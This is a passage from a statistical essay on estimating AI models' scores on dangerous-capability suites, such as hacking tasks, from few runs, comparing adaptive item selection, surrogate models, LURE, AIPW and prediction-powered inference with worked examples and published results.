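An invented suite of ten hacking tasks, each rated from 0 to 20 for difficulty, shows how much these rules can differ. Each task's score is the model's success rate over enough attempts to make trial noise negligible. The evaluator has run two tasks, and the model succeeded 60 per cent of the time on the one rated 5 and 10 per cent of the time on the one rated 17. Of the eight tasks not yet run, three are rated 0, 8 and 11, and the other five are all rated 20.

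The surrogate is a Gaussian process with the kernel from the wing example, an assumed mean of 40 per cent, a standard deviation of 30 points and a length scale of 6. The table gives its predictions and the value of each rule, with each rule's choice in bold.

| | Rated 0 | Rated 8 | Rated 11 | Rated 20 (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success rate | 57% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Distance to the nearest task already run | 5 | 3 | **6** | 3 |
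| Predictive standard deviation (points) | **21** | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Average reduction in variance (squared points) | 76 | 104 | 117 | **141** |
| Standard deviation of the full-suite score after the run (points) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | **2.1** |
| Fisher information, with equal discriminations | 0.245 | **0.250** | 0.226 | 0.103 |

The surrogate's prediction is less certain for the task rated 0 than for the task rated 11, which is furthest from any result but has a known result on each side. For estimating the full-suite score, one of the five tasks rated 20 is a better choice than either. Running one reduces the score's standard deviation from 6.0 points to 2.1, because these tasks make up half the suite and the surrogate assumes that tasks with the same rating have the same success rate. If one of them has an unusual flaw that makes it easy, the surrogate will underestimate the uncertainty.

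Those five tasks have the lowest Fisher information. A model of this ability and most models like it will probably fail them, so the results do little to distinguish one model from another. But the tasks still count towards the full-suite score.

The best item to run next therefore depends on the goal. A developer who wants to know the outcome of every item, perhaps to find weaknesses, should choose the item that most reduces the average variance across items. To estimate the full-suite score, evaluators should choose the item that most reduces the variance of the mean. To rank models, they need items that some of the models pass and others fail. *SecProbe* looks for ability levels with many coding agents but too few informative tasks to tell them apart, and writes new tasks if none in the existing pool fit. This is a sensible way to separate agents, but if the pool keeps changing, there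 is no fixed full-suite score to estimate.

The variances of a Gaussian process do not depend on the results, so if the kernel and its settings stay fixed, an evaluator could use any of the first four rules to plan the whole sequence before the first run. Only the Fisher information rule depends directly on successes and failures, because it uses the model's estimated ability.

### Choosing runs near a threshold

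Engineers face a question similar to the threshold question when they estimate a structure's probability of failure. This is the share of possible loads and material strengths for which, say, the stress in a beam exceeds a safe limit. In most cases the stress is clearly above or below the limit, so the engineer learns most by simulating the cases where this is in doubt.

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published a widely used method, AK-MCS, in 2011. The engineer draws a large random set of inputs, runs the simulator on about a dozen of them and fits a Gaussian process. For each remaining input, the engineer then calculates

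$$U(x)=\frac{|\mu(x)-t|}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $t$ is the limit. This is the distance between the prediction and the limit, in standard deviations. The simulator runs the input with the smallest $U$, the engineer refits the surrogate, and the cycle continues until every $U$ is at least 2. By then, the surrogate gives each input at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being on the wrong side of the limit. The estimated probability of failure is the share of inputs with predictions beyond the limit.

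Bect and colleagues (2012) proposed choosing the run expected to reduce the error in that share the most. This accounts for how many other inputs a run would settle, so a run that resolves a hundred similar borderline cases is worth more than a run on an isolated case, even if the isolated case is more doubtful.

The same reasoning applies when an evaluator counts the tasks on which a model reaches some success rate. Suppose a task in the suite of ten counts if the model solves it in at least a third of attempts. The prediction for the task rated 11 is 0.1 standard deviations from that threshold and the others are all more than 1 away, so AK-MCS would run that task next. Meta's rule for Cybench counts a task if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt then has about an even chance of meeting the rule, so the uncertain tasks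 are ones it fails on nearly every attempt.

The alarm threshold in the 200-task example is different because it applies to the full-suite score. With a Gaussian surrogate, the item that most reduces the variance of that score is also the most useful for deciding whether the score is above 20 per cent. The threshold does affect when to stop. If the estimate is 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points, further runs are unlikely to change the decision, but at 19 per cent they easily could. An evaluator with separate thresholds for ciphers and web attacks could use something like $U$ to decide which category needs more runs.

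Copying the engineers too closely is risky. If a surrogate predicts a 1 per cent success rate, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, on the tasks that every source model failed, AK-MCS would classify those tasks as settled and never run them. Engineers can make the same mistake if their first simulations miss a whole region of failures. Reserving a few runs for the unsolved tasks would guard against this mistake.

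### How much does choosing help?

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* compares adaptive and random selection on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Its item response models were fitted to the results of 102 language models. The targets were six other models, each tested at 61 to 94 points during training. One test measured how well a target's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability.

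With ten random questions and plain accuracy, the predicted rank was wrong by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random questions with item response theory instead reduced the error to 14.1, and also choosing the questions by Fisher information reduced it to 10.1. With 500 questions, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Better scoring therefore accounted for more of the improvement than better selection, and neither made much difference on the longer test. Adaptive selection did more to steady the scores between training checkpoints. It also largely avoided mislabelled questions: about one appeared in every hundred tests of 100 questions, compared with nearly one per test under random selection. Avoiding mislabelled questions helps measure ability, but they still count towards the full-suite score.

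Unlike those tests, *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in the estimated full-suite score. It used a Gaussian process that treated two items as similar if the source models scored similarly on them, and selected the item that most reduced the variance of the mean. It stopped once the estimate had barely moved over the last 30 items and its 95 per cent interval was narrow enough.

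They tested the method on seven benchmarks, with between 44 and 448 models for each. In one version, they chose the ten target models at random. In a harder version, the targets were the ten best models, and they removed the next-best 20 per cent to leave a gap between sources and targets. The table gives their summary of the error across all subset sizes, weighted towards larger subsets. GPQA has graduate-level science questions and BBH has difficult reasoning problems. Each answer is scored as right or wrong.

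| | Plain average, random items | Surrogate, random items | Surrogate, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, random targets | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, strongest targets | 81.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| BBH, random targets | 50.4 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| BBH, strongest targets | 52.6 | 42.0 | 38.4 |

Choosing the items helped in every row, but adding the surrogate helped about two to three times as much. Spreading the items evenly did far worse than either. A sequential version of anchor points scored 867 on GPQA with random targets. Replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability each model gave the correct answer improved that to 50, compared with 45 for the plain average. Pass/fail distances are probably too coarse for this method.

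Coarse results can also stop the method from using its selection rule. Cordero Encinar and colleagues put items with identical source results into one group. They found that a single oversized group biased the estimate under active selection, because the target may do well on some of the group's items and badly on others. Their method therefore picks items at random unless the number of groups is within 10 of the number of items. With right-or-wrong scores, it picked items at random throughout on three of the six benchmarks. In the 200-task example, the 60 tasks that every source model failed would form one group, so there could be at most 141 groups and the method would choose every task at random.

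Afkanpour and colleagues tested two selection rules in their experiment on mathematical skills. One selects the skill with the largest variance, and the other selects the skill that most reduces the average variance. They used half of the 78 skills as candidates and measured the surrogate's error on the other half. The two rules lowered the error at similar rates. The second reduced the surrogate's uncertainty faster, as it was designed to. The comparison did not include random selection.

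### Adaptive testing on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the item response models to answers from three quarters of the models (the source models) and used the rest as targets. To compare adaptive and random subsets fairly, they corrected the scores from both in the same way, using a curve fitted to the source models that converts a short-test result into a full score.

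On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions gave errors 18 to 34 per cent lower than ten random ones. With 25 questions, the advantage fell to between 4 and 21 per cent. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage persisted with more questions when the goal was to estimate a combined score for all eight. With 25 questions, adaptive selection's error was 22 per cent lower, and random selection needed about 55 questions to reach the same error.

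Spagliardi and colleagues found a similar pattern for rankings. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 adversarial prompts, six adaptive questions gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 questions, the correlation was 0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random. They attribute this to the benchmark having only a few highly discriminating questions. An adaptive test uses these up quickly, and a larger random sample is likely to include some of them anyway.

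Random selection sometimes did better than adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 questions, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest checking how much discrimination varies between items before relying on adaptive selection, since it helps little if all items are about equally informative. The check is not a reliable guide, because SafetyBench had one of the widest spreads in discrimination and random selection still did better there.

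These results provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities. The benchmarks Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used measure whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Spagliardi and colleagues used one test of hazardous knowledge, the biology part of WMDP. On it, 78 adaptive questions gave a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.86 for random questions, and with 234 questions the gap was 0.01. They had results from 29 models and used ten as targets in each split, so the method worked with only 19 source models. But a multiple-choice question takes one short answer, while an agent may spend hours on a hacking task. Spagliardi and colleagues leave agent evaluations to future work.

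The evidence suggests that adaptive testing would give the evaluator with 40 hacking tasks a modest benefit at best. Most of the large gains came from tests of 10 to 25 questions, with many more source models than an evaluator of dangerous capabilities is likely to have. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also identifies a problem with very strong target models. An adaptive test soon reaches the items that no source model solved, and the item response model gives all of them the same maximum difficulty, so the test has no basis for choosing between them.

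### Waiting for results, and comparing models

Sequential selection takes longer because each choice depends on earlier results. If each attempt takes two hours, running 40 tasks one at a time takes 80 hours. A fixed subset of 40 tasks can run in parallel, so with enough computers it takes two hours.

The obvious compromise is to run items in batches. Five rounds of eight tasks would take ten hours. The evaluator should choose each batch as a whole, because the items with the highest individual scores may be near-duplicates. In the suite of ten, the five items that are individually best for estimating the full-suite score are the five tasks rated 20. If they are as alike as the surrogate assumes, running all five would waste four runs, though running two might still be worthwhile to check that assumption. When Cordero Encinar and colleagues chose batches of two or five items jointly, their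 estimates were about as accurate as with single items, so most of the delay seems avoidable.

Giving different items to different models is harder to work around. If two models attempt the same items, an unusually easy selection raises both scores, and much of the error cancels when the evaluator compares them. Suppose each score has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of about 7.1 points if the models get separate random samples, but about 4.5 points if they share a sample and the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.6. A sequential design loses some of this benefit because the models share only some of their items.

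Comparing abilities estimated with item response theory is a partial remedy, but the comparison is only as good as the item response model. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend a fixed subset when comparability and simplicity matter most, and on several of their benchmarks it was nearly as accurate as the adaptive test. Ling and colleagues advise evaluators who use adaptive tests to keep a complete log of which items each model received and in what order, because nobody can reproduce the result without it.

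## Turning chosen items into an estimate of the full score

The plain average of the results on the chosen items works as an estimate of the full-suite score when the items are picked at random. But an acquisition rule favours some kinds of item over others, so the average over the items it chooses is usually biased.

A six-task example shows this. The surrogate gives the model a 50 per cent chance of solving each of tasks A and B, and a 10 per cent chance of solving each of C, D, E and F. The evaluator can run two tasks and draws them one at a time without replacement. Fisher information is nearly three times as high for A and B as for the others, so the evaluator makes each of them three times as likely to be drawn as any other task. Suppose the model would solve A and B and fail the rest, so its full-suite score is 33 per cent. The evaluator runs both A and B 26 per cent of the time, one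 of them 61 per cent and neither 13 per cent. The plain average is then 100, 50 or 0 per cent, and its mean over many repetitions is 56 per cent, 23 points too high.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, studied the same bias in active learning, where developers choose which examples to label when they train a model. They checked 15 highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither dealt with it.

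One remedy is a plug-in estimate, which uses the surrogate's predictions in place of the missing results. The other is a corrected estimate, which uses the known selection probabilities to remove the bias.

### Plug-in estimates

Let $C$ be the set of items that the evaluator ran, $U$ the set of the others, and $\hat Y_j$ the surrogate's prediction for item $j$. The plug-in estimate is

$$\hat S_{\text{plug}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{j\in C} Y_j + \sum_{j\in U}\hat Y_j\Big)$$

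The engineer's average over 500 flying conditions was an estimate of this kind, and so is the item response theory estimate. Suppose the evaluator runs A and C from the six tasks and the results are 1 and 0. The predictions for the other four add up to 0.8, so the estimate is 1.8 out of 6, or 30 per cent. The estimate averages 31 per cent over all possible draws, close to the true score of 33 per cent. The remaining bias comes entirely from the surrogate's errors on the tasks the evaluator did not run.

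Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, developed this approach for a slightly different problem. They had an image classifier's answer for every picture, but correct labels were expensive. Their estimate of the classifier's average loss (its penalty for wrong answers) is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x_j)\,L\big(f(x_j),y\big)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the classifier's answer for picture $x_j$, $L$ is the penalty if the correct label is $y$, and $p(y\mid x_j)$ is the surrogate's probability for that label. The inner sum is the expected penalty on one picture. The new labels enter only by retraining the surrogate. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities is in the opposite position, because running the model is expensive and checking its answer is usually cheap. The surrogate then has to predict the score itself, but the averaging works the same way.

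In one test, Kossen and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits with all the sevens removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included sevens. Their acquisition rule selects images where more data would reduce the surrogate's uncertainty and where the label affects the estimated loss. It chose many sevens at first, then fewer once the surrogate had learned about them. The plug-in estimate had a smaller error than the estimates from random sampling and from LURE, the reweighting method described below.

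In a second test, on three collections of photographs, the plug-in estimate used no new labels but still had a smaller error than LURE did with up to 50. The surrogates had learned from 40,000 images of the same kind as the test images, so they already predicted the labels well. When Kossen and colleagues stopped retraining the surrogate in the test with the missing sevens, both methods did poorly. They also found that almost all of the plug-in error at the start of that test came from imperfect training of the surrogate, so a plug-in estimate is about as good as its surrogate.

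### Weighting results by their chance of selection

The second remedy starts from a simple fact about a single random draw. Suppose the evaluator picks item $j$ with probability $q_j$ and divides its score by $Nq_j$. The expected value is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j\,\frac{Y_j}{Nq_j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Y_j = S$$

An item with a higher chance of selection counts for proportionally less each time it is chosen. This cancels the selection probabilities, so the estimate is right on average whatever they are, as long as none is zero.

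With several draws and no repeats, this weighting alone is no longer correct, because the evaluator cannot draw an item twice. Let $i_m$ be the item on draw $m$ and $q_m$ the probability it had at that point. Farquhar and colleagues build an estimate from each draw:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t<m} Y_{i_t} + \frac{Y_{i_m}}{q_m}\Big)$$

The first part is the total of the results so far, which the evaluator knows exactly. The second part has an expected value equal to the total of all the remaining items, by the same cancellation as before. So every $a_m$ equals $S$ on average, and so does any average of them with weights fixed in advance. The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, is one such average. For $n$ draws it simplifies to

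$$\hat S_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m Y_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-n}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Just before draw $m$, $N-m+1$ items remain. If they all have the same chance of being drawn, the bracket is zero, every weight is 1 and LURE is the plain average. An item with a more than equal chance gets a weight below 1. The fraction in front shrinks the adjustment as the evaluator runs more of the suite, and the estimate is exact when $n=N$.

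The surrogate affects LURE only through the probabilities. A bad surrogate leads to badly chosen probabilities, but the evaluator still knows them, so they still cancel. With the six tasks, LURE gives 56 per cent when the evaluator draws both A and B, 30 or 32 per cent when they draw only one of them (depending on the order), and 0 per cent when they draw neither. The mean is exactly 33.3 per cent.

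Farquhar and colleagues also show that LURE would have no error if each item's probability of being drawn were proportional to its score. For the six tasks, that means giving A and B an even chance and never drawing the others. This requires already knowing the results, so people who use LURE try to make the probabilities follow the surrogate's predictions instead.

### Adding a correction for the surrogate's errors

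LURE uses predictions to choose items and then leaves them out of the estimate. Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, uses them in both places. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, apply it to actively chosen data. The evaluator decides separately for each item whether to run it, with probability $\pi_j$. Let $\xi_j$ be 1 if item $j$ runs and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

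$$\hat S_{\text{AIPW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\hat Y_j + \frac{\xi_j}{\pi_j}\,(Y_j-\hat Y_j)\right)$$

The first term is the prediction and the second is a correction, which is zero for items that were not run. Since $\xi_j$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_j$, $\xi_j/\pi_j$ averages 1. The correction therefore averages $Y_j-\hat Y_j$, and adding it to the prediction gives $Y_j$ on average, even if the predictions are inaccurate.

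If every item has the same chance, the sum of the corrections becomes a simple average over a random sample of $n$ items:

$$\hat S_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in C}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that survey statisticians have had the same formula since 1976.

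In the 200-task example, the model solved 6 of the 40 random tasks, or 15 per cent. Suppose the surrogate's predictions average 11 per cent over the whole suite but 9 per cent over those 40. The surrogate's average was 6 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 11 plus 6, or 17 per cent. This is higher than the plain average because the surrogate's predictions imply that the sample was slightly harder than the suite. The plug-in estimate would be 12 per cent.

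The standard error has the same form as for a plain average, with the variance of the surrogate's errors in place of the variance of the scores. In the sample of 40, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.36. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error would fall from 5.1 points to 3.5. The correction is also a rough measurement of the surrogate's bias. With 40 tasks and errors that size, the evaluator couldn't confidently detect a bias smaller than about 7 points.

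The proof assumes that the predictions do not depend on which items the evaluator ran. That assumption fails if the evaluator fits the surrogate to the same 40 results and then uses those results to measure its errors. A surrogate that had memorised the 40 results would have no errors on them, so the correction would be zero. One solution is to split the sample, so that each result corrects a prediction from a surrogate that was not fitted to it.

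Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, applied AIPW to shortened benchmarks. For each target model, they fitted a ridge regression that predicts the target's result on a question from the source models' results on that question. They fitted it on the same 50 questions they used for the correction, so their version is only approximately unbiased. It did about as well as gp-IRT when targets and sources came from the same pool. When the targets were stronger than the sources, it still beat the plain average, but by less.

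A sequential design avoids the problem if each correction uses the surrogate as it stood before the draw. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a surrogate similar to item response theory with several abilities, which they fit to past models' results. After each draw they calculate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j + \frac{Y_{i_m}-\hat Y_{i_m}}{N q_m}$$

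with the predictions and probabilities from before that draw, and the final estimate is the average over all draws. In their tests, this matched the precision of random sampling with up to five times fewer questions. Their data covered more than 4,400 models and 21,500 questions, far more than a dangerous-capability evaluation would offer. The method also puts each item back in the pool after drawing it. With 40 draws from 200 tasks, about four would repeat an earlier task even if every task had the same chance, and more would if the chances were uneven.

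### What the correction costs

Removing the bias can make an estimate less precise. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine LURE with predictions by replacing each score in the LURE formula with

$$Y_j-\lambda(\hat Y_j-\bar P)$$

where $\bar P$ is the average prediction over the whole suite and $\lambda$ controls how much the predictions count. The subtracted part adds up to zero over the suite, so the average stays the same and the estimate is still unbiased.

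The table below compares the methods on the six tasks, with $\lambda=1$ in the last row. In the first case, the model solves only A and B. In the second, it also solves C and D, for which the surrogate predicted a 10 per cent chance of success. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error over all possible draws.

| | Mean estimate (true score 33%) | Typical error (points) | Mean estimate (true score 67%) | Typical error (points) |
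|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random tasks | 33% | 30 | 67% | 30 |
| Plain average, chosen tasks | 56% | 38 | 78% | 29 |
| Plug-in | 31% | 6 | 39% | 29 |
| LURE | 33% | 17 | 67% | 35 |
| LURE with predictions | 33% | 6 | 67% | 39 |

When the surrogate is roughly right, using its predictions makes the estimate far more precise, with or without a correction. When it is badly wrong, the plug-in estimate is nearly always much too low and never exceeds 53 per cent. The corrected estimates are right on average but vary more than estimates from a simple random sample. If the evaluator draws C and D, LURE with predictions gives 189 per cent. Capping such estimates at 100 per cent would make each one more sensible but bring back some bias.

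The variance of AIPW shows where the trouble comes from. For a fixed suite and separate decisions about each item, it is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_j}-1\right)$$

(Zrnic and Candès have one more term, because they treat the items themselves as a sample from a larger population. If the evaluator insists on exactly 40 runs, the decisions are no longer separate and the variance also depends on each pair's chance of running together, as in the formula in *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026).)

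An item adds a lot of variance if its prediction is wrong and its selection probability is small. Suppose the surrogate predicts with high confidence that the model will fail a hacking task, so the evaluator gives the task a 2 per cent chance of running, but the model can solve it. Usually the task doesn't run, and the estimate leaves out the half point it is worth. When it does run, the success raises the estimate by 25 points. Ten such tasks would give the estimate a standard deviation of 11 points on their own, compared with about 3 if each had a 20 per cent chance of running. The tasks that every source model failed are obvious candidates for this kind of error.

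Mixing in some uniform sampling limits these errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) estimates how reliable the surrogate's uncertainty scores are and moves the sampling probabilities towards uniform when the scores are unreliable. If every task has at least a 10 per cent chance of being sampled, a single unexpected success can raise the estimate by at most 5 points.

Poor predictions also cost precision under equal probabilities. If all the predictions are identical, prediction-powered inference gives the plain average, so nothing is lost. But if the surrogate gave 90 per cent to every task that the model fails and 10 per cent to every task it solves, the standard error in the 200-task example would rise from 5 points to 9. A refinement called PPI++ guards against this by multiplying the predictions by a factor $\lambda$:

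$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in C}Y_j+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in C}\hat Y_j\right)$$

At $\lambda=1$ this estimator is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at $\lambda=0$ it is the plain average. The best $\lambda$ is roughly the slope of a line fitted to the scores against the predictions. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same sample adds a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.

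Predictions can also rank the tasks correctly but be on the wrong scale. For example, a surrogate built from weaker models might predict half the true chance of success on every task. The correction removes the average error, but the errors still differ between easy and hard tasks, which adds variance. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), van der Laan and van der Laan recommend rescaling the predictions to fit the observed results before applying the correction. They show that rescaling with a straight line is nearly equivalent to PPI++ in large samples.

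### Rules that always pick the top item

Every correction above divides by the probability that an item was selected. Most of the sequential designs described earlier run the item with the highest acquisition score, so that item has a probability of 1 and every other item has a probability of 0. Items with a probability of 0 have no results to reweight, so no correction of this kind is possible. The same is true of a fixed set of anchor items. A plug-in estimate can still use the results because it doesn't need selection probabilities.

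Farquhar and colleagues show that using LURE anyway with a rule that never selects some items makes the estimate too low by those items' contribution to the average. For example, if the rule never selects the 60 hacking tasks that every source model failed, and the target would solve 18 of them, LURE's estimate will be 9 points too low on average. AIPW would leave the surrogate's errors on those tasks uncorrected.

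They suggest turning the acquisition scores into probabilities, or occasionally picking a task uniformly at random instead of following the rule. Both make the estimate unbiased, but the second can waste most of the runs. With 200 tasks, 40 runs and a 10 per cent chance of a random pick each time, about four runs would be random. Those four would carry roughly nine-tenths of the total weight in LURE, so the other 36 would hardly affect the estimate.

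The evaluator could instead run 25 tasks chosen by the rule and 15 drawn at random from the remaining 175. The first 25 results enter the full score directly, and the random 15 provide an unbiased estimate for the rest. If the remaining tasks vary as much as the original sample of 40 did, the standard error is about 7.8 points, compared with 5.1 for 40 random tasks. To match the 40 random tasks, the 25 chosen runs would have to improve the surrogate enough to close that gap.

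### Tests on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested LURE on the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They used five classification tasks: rating the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), separating subjective from objective sentences, rating the tone of financial news, detecting hate speech, and answering the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Each pool had between 2,200 and 10,000 items, and they labelled up to 400.

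Earlier versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes too much compute when the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada and colleagues instead used a fixed surrogate, a language model with up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt. They sampled items with higher probability when the surrogate's and the target's answers disagreed, and raised any very low probability to a tenth of what uniform sampling would give. They could often use a small surrogate to choose test items for a model ten times its size.

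LURE typically reduced the squared estimation error by 25 to 50 per cent compared with random sampling, which means the typical distance from the true value fell by about 13 to 29 per cent. The median reduction in squared error was 32 per cent in the main comparison, and some reductions were as large as 80 per cent. Plug-in estimates with the same fixed surrogates were mostly much worse, the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues had found, probably because a few dozen examples in a prompt make a much cruder surrogate than training on 40,000 images.

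The variant most relevant to capability evaluations assumes that all the correct answers are known and that running the target is what uses resources. In a test of this variant, LURE beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

The clearest failure came on SST-2, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama with examples in its prompt served as both surrogate and target. With 400 labels, the squared error was more than three times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues found that 67 per cent of the 136 reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. A strong surrogate predicts a low loss for the target on such a review, which gives the review a low probability of being sampled. If it is sampled, its very large loss gets a large weight. Removing those reviews solved the problem, which hadn't occurred with the weaker 7-billion-parameter surrogate.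 In a hacking suite, a task with a faulty checker could cause a similar error, though scores between 0 and 1 limit its size.

Weak surrogates caused milder failures. On MMLU, the smaller Llama answered 42 per cent of the questions correctly. When it was the surrogate for the strongest target, the squared error with 300 labels was 40 per cent higher than with random sampling, although Berrada and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

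They also proposed a way to estimate LURE's error from a single run, since an evaluator will not repeat the whole procedure 100 times. The method resamples the weighted results many times with replacement and measures how much their average varies. Because LURE is unbiased, its variance equals its expected squared error. The method's nominal 95 per cent intervals are for this squared error, not for the model's score. They contained the true value 88 per cent of the time overall, and about 94 per cent of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels. The resampling treats the results as independent even though each selection can depend on earlier ones, so the method has no theoretical guarantee, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note. Their own intervals for the score do have one in large samples.

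Llama 2 dates from 2023, and every task in these tests needs only a one-word answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) covers newer models, including proprietary ones, and tasks with free-form answers. It groups items by a surrogate's uncertainty about the meaning of the answer and samples more heavily from groups with more expected variation. This reduced the number of labels needed for the same precision by an average of 22.9 per cent. If the same reduction applied to the hacking suite, 40 tasks chosen this way would give the same precision as about 52 random ones, and the standard error would fall from 5.1 points to 4.3.

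## How the accuracy of a surrogate is estimated, and why the methods disagree

A plug-in estimate is about as accurate as the surrogate behind it, so an evaluator who reports one needs to know how large the surrogate's errors are. Researchers in surrogate modelling commonly warn that there is no consensus on the most reliable way to estimate those errors.

*Review of Metamodeling Techniques in Support of Engineering Design Optimization* (Wang and Shan, 2006) called validation a challenging task and collected advice that depended on the type of surrogate. One group recommended checking a simple polynomial by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others, and checking a Gaussian process by leaving out about a tenth of the runs at a time. Another researcher found that leaving out single runs was an insufficient check. That check measures how much a surrogate changes when it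 loses a run, and a surrogate that barely changes can still be wrong.

Later comparisons haven't settled which estimate is most accurate. *Comparing error estimation measures for polynomial and kriging approximation of noise-free functions* (Goel, Haftka and Shyy) tried several error estimates on a set of test problems, with 1,000 different choices of runs for each problem. For Gaussian processes, the surrogate's predictive variance, averaged over all inputs, matched the actual error very well, and cross-validation (predicting some runs from the others) did reasonably well. But *Weighted Leave-One-Out Cross Validation* (Pronzato and Rendas, 2025) found that estimates based on the averaged predictive variance were less accurate than a new form of cross-validation.

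The warning still holds, though engineers agree on more than it suggests. A separate set of test runs is the most trustworthy check when feasible, and how the methods that do without one fail is fairly well understood. Some of the disagreement arises because "accuracy" can refer to at least four different quantities.

### Four quantities called accuracy

The item error, $Y_j-\hat Y_j$, is the target's score on one item minus the surrogate's prediction. It matters to someone who wants to know whether the model can do a particular task.

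The average squared error summarises the item errors over the $m$ items that the evaluator did not run:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in U}(Y_j-\hat Y_j)^2$$

Engineers usually want this one, because they need a surrogate that works everywhere.

The score error is the error in the full-suite score. For a plug-in estimate, it is

$$\hat S_{\text{plug}}-S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in U}(\hat Y_j-Y_j)$$

The fourth quantity is the typical score error over many target models. Most published error figures for shortened benchmarks are of this kind, including the 2 points that Maia Polo and colleagues reported for MMLU. These figures apply to a new model only if it resembles the models on which the error was measured.

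An evaluator who must decide whether one model has crossed a threshold needs the score error for that model. The average squared error does not determine it, because item errors may or may not cancel. Suppose each of the $m$ errors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the score error is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{N}\sqrt{m\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

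In the 200-task example, $m$ is 160, and we set $\sigma$ to 0.4, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result when the chance of success is 20 per cent. If the errors are independent, the full-suite score is typically off by 2.5 points. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises this to 4.1 points, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 10.4. The average squared error per task is 0.16 in all three cases.

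Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors matters. It arises when every prediction shares an error of about 13 points and the rest of each error is independent. The shared error might occur, for example, because the surrogate underestimates the target's general ability. Averaging over 160 tasks largely cancels the independent parts but does not reduce the shared part, and neither would averaging over 2,000 tasks.

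The shared error is also hard to detect. Evaluating a single target model gives only one example of it, which isn't enough to estimate its usual size. The random sample used for a corrected estimate also gives an estimate of the shared error for the current target, but only a rough one, with a standard error of about 5 or 6 points for 40 tasks and errors of this size.

A surrogate can also have large item errors but no score error. If the model would solve exactly 20 per cent of the unrun tasks and the surrogate predicts 20 per cent for each, the average squared error is again 0.16, but the estimated full-suite score is correct.

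### Held-out results and the predictivity coefficient

The most direct way to estimate the average squared error is to set some results aside, fit the surrogate to the others and compare its predictions with the held-out results. But this leaves the surrogate with fewer results to learn from. An evaluator who sets aside 10 of 40 hacking tasks fits the surrogate to only 30. *Resampling Strategies to Improve Surrogate Model-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) raises the same objection for expensive simulations. *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020), which deals with simulations of heat and fluid flow, had no test sample and checked the surrogate by splitting the runs into groups and predicting each group from the rest.

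Ten held-out tasks also provide very little information about a surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the surrogate gives every task a 10 per cent chance of success, but the model would solve 15 per cent of them. The true average squared error is 0.13. About one time in five, a random sample of ten tasks will include none that the model can solve, and the estimated error will then be 0.01.

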